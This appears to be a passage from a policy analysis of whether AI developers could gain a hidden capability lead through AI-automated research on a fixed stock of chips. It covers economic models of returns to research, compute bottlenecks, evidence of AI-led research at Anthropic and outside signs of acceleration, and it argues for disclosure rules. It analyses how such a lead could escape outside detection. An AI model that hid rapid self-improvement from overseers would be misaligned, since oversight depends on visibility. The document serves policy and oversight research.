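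But outsiders can't assume that a rival needs equally large research clusters. Followers can learn from papers, rumors and the leaders' models, and skip many of the failed experiments. This may explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI did. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show how much computing power followers save.

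## Whether a lead could grow unseen on existing data centers

People still direct the research that gives developers better methods. If AI systems could do it instead, a developer might improve its models rapidly without adding a single chip. This is the idea behind a software-only takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The argument has four steps:

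1. AI systems become able to do AI research about as well as people.
2. A developer runs many copies of them on the chips it already has.
3. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable or allow more copies to run on the same chips.
4. The improved researchers find the next improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that automating AI research and development could lead to extremely fast progress without any additional chips. They consider two obstacles besides diminishing returns: training a model from scratch takes months, and experiments often need a lot of computing. They think developers might find ways around both.

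### Returns to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple model of how methods improve:

improvement in A per unit of time = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts.

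Suppose for now that research effort depends only on the number of AI researchers. On fixed chips, that number rises in proportion to A, because a system that needs half the computation can run twice as many copies. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), so growth speeds up if φ + λ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as

returns to research = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

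| φ | Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

With returns of 2, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. The efficiency of real algorithms must have a limit, so the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to that limit. Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much progress would speed up when AI first takes over the research.

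Returns to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as long as both are steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple each year, which gives returns of 1. If efficiency rose 6× per year, returns would be ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6, and at 2.5× they would be about 0.8. The disputed estimates of algorithmic progress therefore give returns on both sides of 1, the threshold between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up.

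Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's paper draws heavily on the same earlier estimates, so it isn't independent support for that view.

### When fixed chips stop the growth

Research also needs chips for experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing if σ is above 1, for example by designing experiments more carefully, but not if σ is below 1, because someone eventually has to test the ideas on a large number of chips.

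Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs as

F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is research computing, L is human and AI labor, and γ is the weight of computing. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).) The next table keeps computing fixed and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
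|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, research effort can't more than double, even with a billion AI researchers. Growth can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If φ were above 1, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. At σ = 1, the condition for accelerating growth is φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1. When σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, as in the version without experiments.

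But a compute limit doesn't rule out a large temporary lead. If computing had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, effort could rise almost tenfold at σ = 0.5 before it leveled off, and a developer could get well ahead of its rivals in that time.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate, σ = 2.58, makes a software-only takeoff look possible.

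They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their equations don't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

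Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that each company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge, and badly weakens the estimate that points to a bottleneck. The ratio is also doubtful, since experiments took up most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

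The disagreement is about how large experiments must be to be informative. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that they make the largest training runs more productive in the same proportion, so a developer can't run any more experiments at the new frontier. The reduction in compute helps only if smaller experiments remain informative.

Fixed chips could also stop progress in another way. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

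capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern (hopeful for developers, at least). Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building larger models. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

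AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than others. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without growth in computing or human labor. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Their condition is

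returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained per unit of ln A > 1

With their values of 1 for the returns and 6.5 for the last term, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If that gain came entirely from the 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. The feedback would then be too weak to sustain itself.

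The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and labor is only part of research effort, which makes the conclusion look safer. But the 15% threshold is based on algorithmic progress of 3× per year. At 6× it would fall to just over 9%, almost the same as the estimate, and at 10× to about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of each point to rise as AI improves.

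In a July note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors called the calibration a loose first draft. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tests of AI systems working alone have produced less impressive results than the productivity surveys. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to try to improve a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

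The test was hard because the starting point was already highly optimized. This fits the view in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, the agents have made the easy improvements.

Tadepalli models a related question, how far AI labor can replace human labor in research, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments stops the process. A result favorable to a takeoff in that model therefore wouldn't show that one could happen with a fixed supply of chips.

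### A site that doesn't change for a year

Suppose a developer adds nothing to its 100,000 H100e data center for a year. In one scenario, its algorithmic efficiency rises 6× over that year. In another, AI does much of the research and efficiency rises 36×, twice the rate on a logarithmic scale.

| At the end of the year | 6× | 36× |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the building | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
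| Old-method chips needed to match it | 600,000 H100e | 3.6 million H100e |
| Gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 12 points | About 23 points |
| Chips needed for a job that once took all 100,000 | 16,700 H100e | 2,800 H100e |

The gains in points use the 6.5 from Cunningham and colleagues, and assume that the better methods work equally well at any scale.

The satellite images, permits and chip sales are identical in the two cases, and so is the electricity bill if the chips are equally busy. A rival whose methods improved only 6× would need six times as many chips to keep up. Building that much would take about 18 months if the rival grew as fast as the largest site, which has doubled every seven months. Outsiders would easily notice the new buildings and could conclude that the rival was ahead.

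The images are still useful because they help estimate the developer's computing capacity, which limits what it can do even with better methods. The clearest limit is on the number of operations in a training run, which a better algorithm can use more efficiently but can't increase. In 90 days, 100,000 H100e can perform at most 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or about 4.6 × 10^26 at 30% of peak speed.

The number of chips also limits how many large experiments the site can run at once. If each one needs 10,000 H100e, the site can run ten at a time, however many AI researchers it has. This limit is the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's less favorable version, and an outsider who knows the number of chips can estimate it.

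The limit on the number of AI researchers is much looser. If half the chips run AI researchers and each copy needs two H100e, the site can run 25,000 copies at the start of the year. If the efficiency gains apply fully to inference, it can run 150,000 equally capable copies at the end of the year in the slower case and 900,000 in the faster one. An analyst can turn a chip count into a maximum number of copies only by also knowing how many chips each copy needs. A developer might prefer to run fewer, more capable copies.

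Data center figures also help narrow down who could be involved. A developer with 1,000 H100e that copied all of the leader's methods would still have only 1% of the leader's computing capacity. But small developers can quickly become able to reproduce an older capability, as the last row of the table shows.

### AI-led research at Anthropic

Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence about AI-led research in 2026. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and use of computing power. The company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

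The figure comes from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic rated its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its work at AL5.

Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work. According to Mint, the 90% includes the work that Claude leads, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

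In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Outsiders learned this from the company, which chose what to measure and when to publish it. They could not have counted the agents from chip data.

The 26% share also doesn't measure how much research has sped up, since Claude could lead many minor tasks while people do the slow ones. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress in its September system card, a document on a new model's abilities and risks. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5× or more.

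On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at the company and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

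METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

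AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may speed up progress on tasks that are easy to check but not on broader abilities.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it, perhaps 80%, to AI. Even perfect data on chips and buildings would therefore not have revealed the change.

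Anthropic was also gaining access to a lot of new computing capacity, including all of Colossus 1, so this wasn't a software-only takeoff. It also doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can double the pace of research without making each further doubling faster. METR's evidence isn't fully independent of theirs, because their paper's lead author works at METR.

Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency was rising 6× per year before the acceleration, and training compute kept growing at the same rate throughout. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would have to rise about 45× per year if compute grew 1.55× per year, and about 130× if compute grew 5×. Such large numbers are a reason for caution, and some of the higher scores may come from better preparation for the kinds of tasks in the tests.

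Anthropic staff who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the earlier table's σ = 0.5 column, 12 times as much labor would raise research effort by a factor of 1.85, close to METR's 1.9. A compute bottleneck would explain the gap between 12 and 1.9, but exaggerated self-reports would explain it just as well. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 12 comes from informal polls about the newest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year.

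METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress and saw no significant ones. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. So outsiders can't use the most relevant evidence to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

### Signs visible from outside

Outsiders can look for indirect signs that a company has moved chips from customers to research. For example, if a developer gains computing capacity but tightens its customers' usage limits, the missing capacity may have gone to its researchers, though it may also have gone to new customers. Growing demand caused Anthropic's shortage before it leased Colossus 1.

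A developer can also free chips without rationing service. If customers use 50,000 H100e and inference becomes six times as efficient, the same service needs only about 8,300. The other 41,700 can go to research without customers noticing.

Comparing revenue with capacity can give a rough estimate of how many chips serve customers. Anthropic's lease with SpaceX works out at roughly $46,000 per GPU per year. If Anthropic earned $40 billion a year and spent half of it on serving customers at that price, it would need about 430,000 such GPUs. Any GPUs beyond that number could be available for research.

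The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% of revenue. At 30% the number would be 260,000, and at 70% it would be 610,000. Prices and efficiency also change within months. The method might reveal that a company has several times as many chips as its customers need, but it couldn't detect a shift of 20% toward research.

The most direct sign of such a lead is a jump in capability when a new model comes out. In the unchanged-site example, the faster developer gains about 12 more points in a year than the slower one, which is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If analysts knew that the site hadn't grown and had ruled out rented capacity elsewhere, they could attribute most of the jump to better methods or data.

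But they would have to wait for the release. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. By November 5, at least three months had passed since the oldest finished training. In four months, the faster developer in the example would gain about 4 points more than the slower one without releasing anything.

The delay affected how people read the trend in 2026. Thezvi argues that, based on public models alone, one can still claim that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That claim is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

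A company can shorten the delay by publishing results for a model it doesn't release. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Anthropic did this in April, publishing test scores for a model it didn't plan to offer to the public. But publishing is voluntary, and a developer that wanted to hide its lead wouldn't do it.

### What disclosure could add

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic has an interest in providing that evidence itself, but the METR assessment supports this argument.

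Company evidence still needs outside review. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It recommended that staff surveys include more people and more detailed answer options.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict on the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

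Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams' access. They could see unreleased models, which would remove the delay that outsiders face. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

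Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep a new training method secret, but a weaker one for withholding totals, such as how much computing goes to each purpose.

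Those totals would be useful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI on research by multiplying the share of research and development spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies. They put the second number at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of that spending. If algorithmic efficiency rises 6× per year instead of 3×, about 31% could be enough. An outsider who knew the spending share could tell whether a company was near these levels.

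No company publishes that share. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications.

Anthropic has published a different split, between safety and other work. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures don't show how Anthropic divides its chips between research and customers, or between running experiments and running AI researchers. They also cover only one week, so a single large training run could change the percentages.

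Current law requires AI developers to disclose little about their internal research. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the early transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on signs of automated research. California's SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries go to officials rather than the public, and they may not cover the pace of research or the number of chips used for it.

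A law could instead require each large developer to report its total computing capacity every quarter and how much of it goes to customers, experiments, final training runs and AI researchers. Outsiders could compare the total with their own estimates from sites and chip sales, which would make it harder for a company to leave out a large cluster. Checking how the company splits that capacity among uses would require access to its records.
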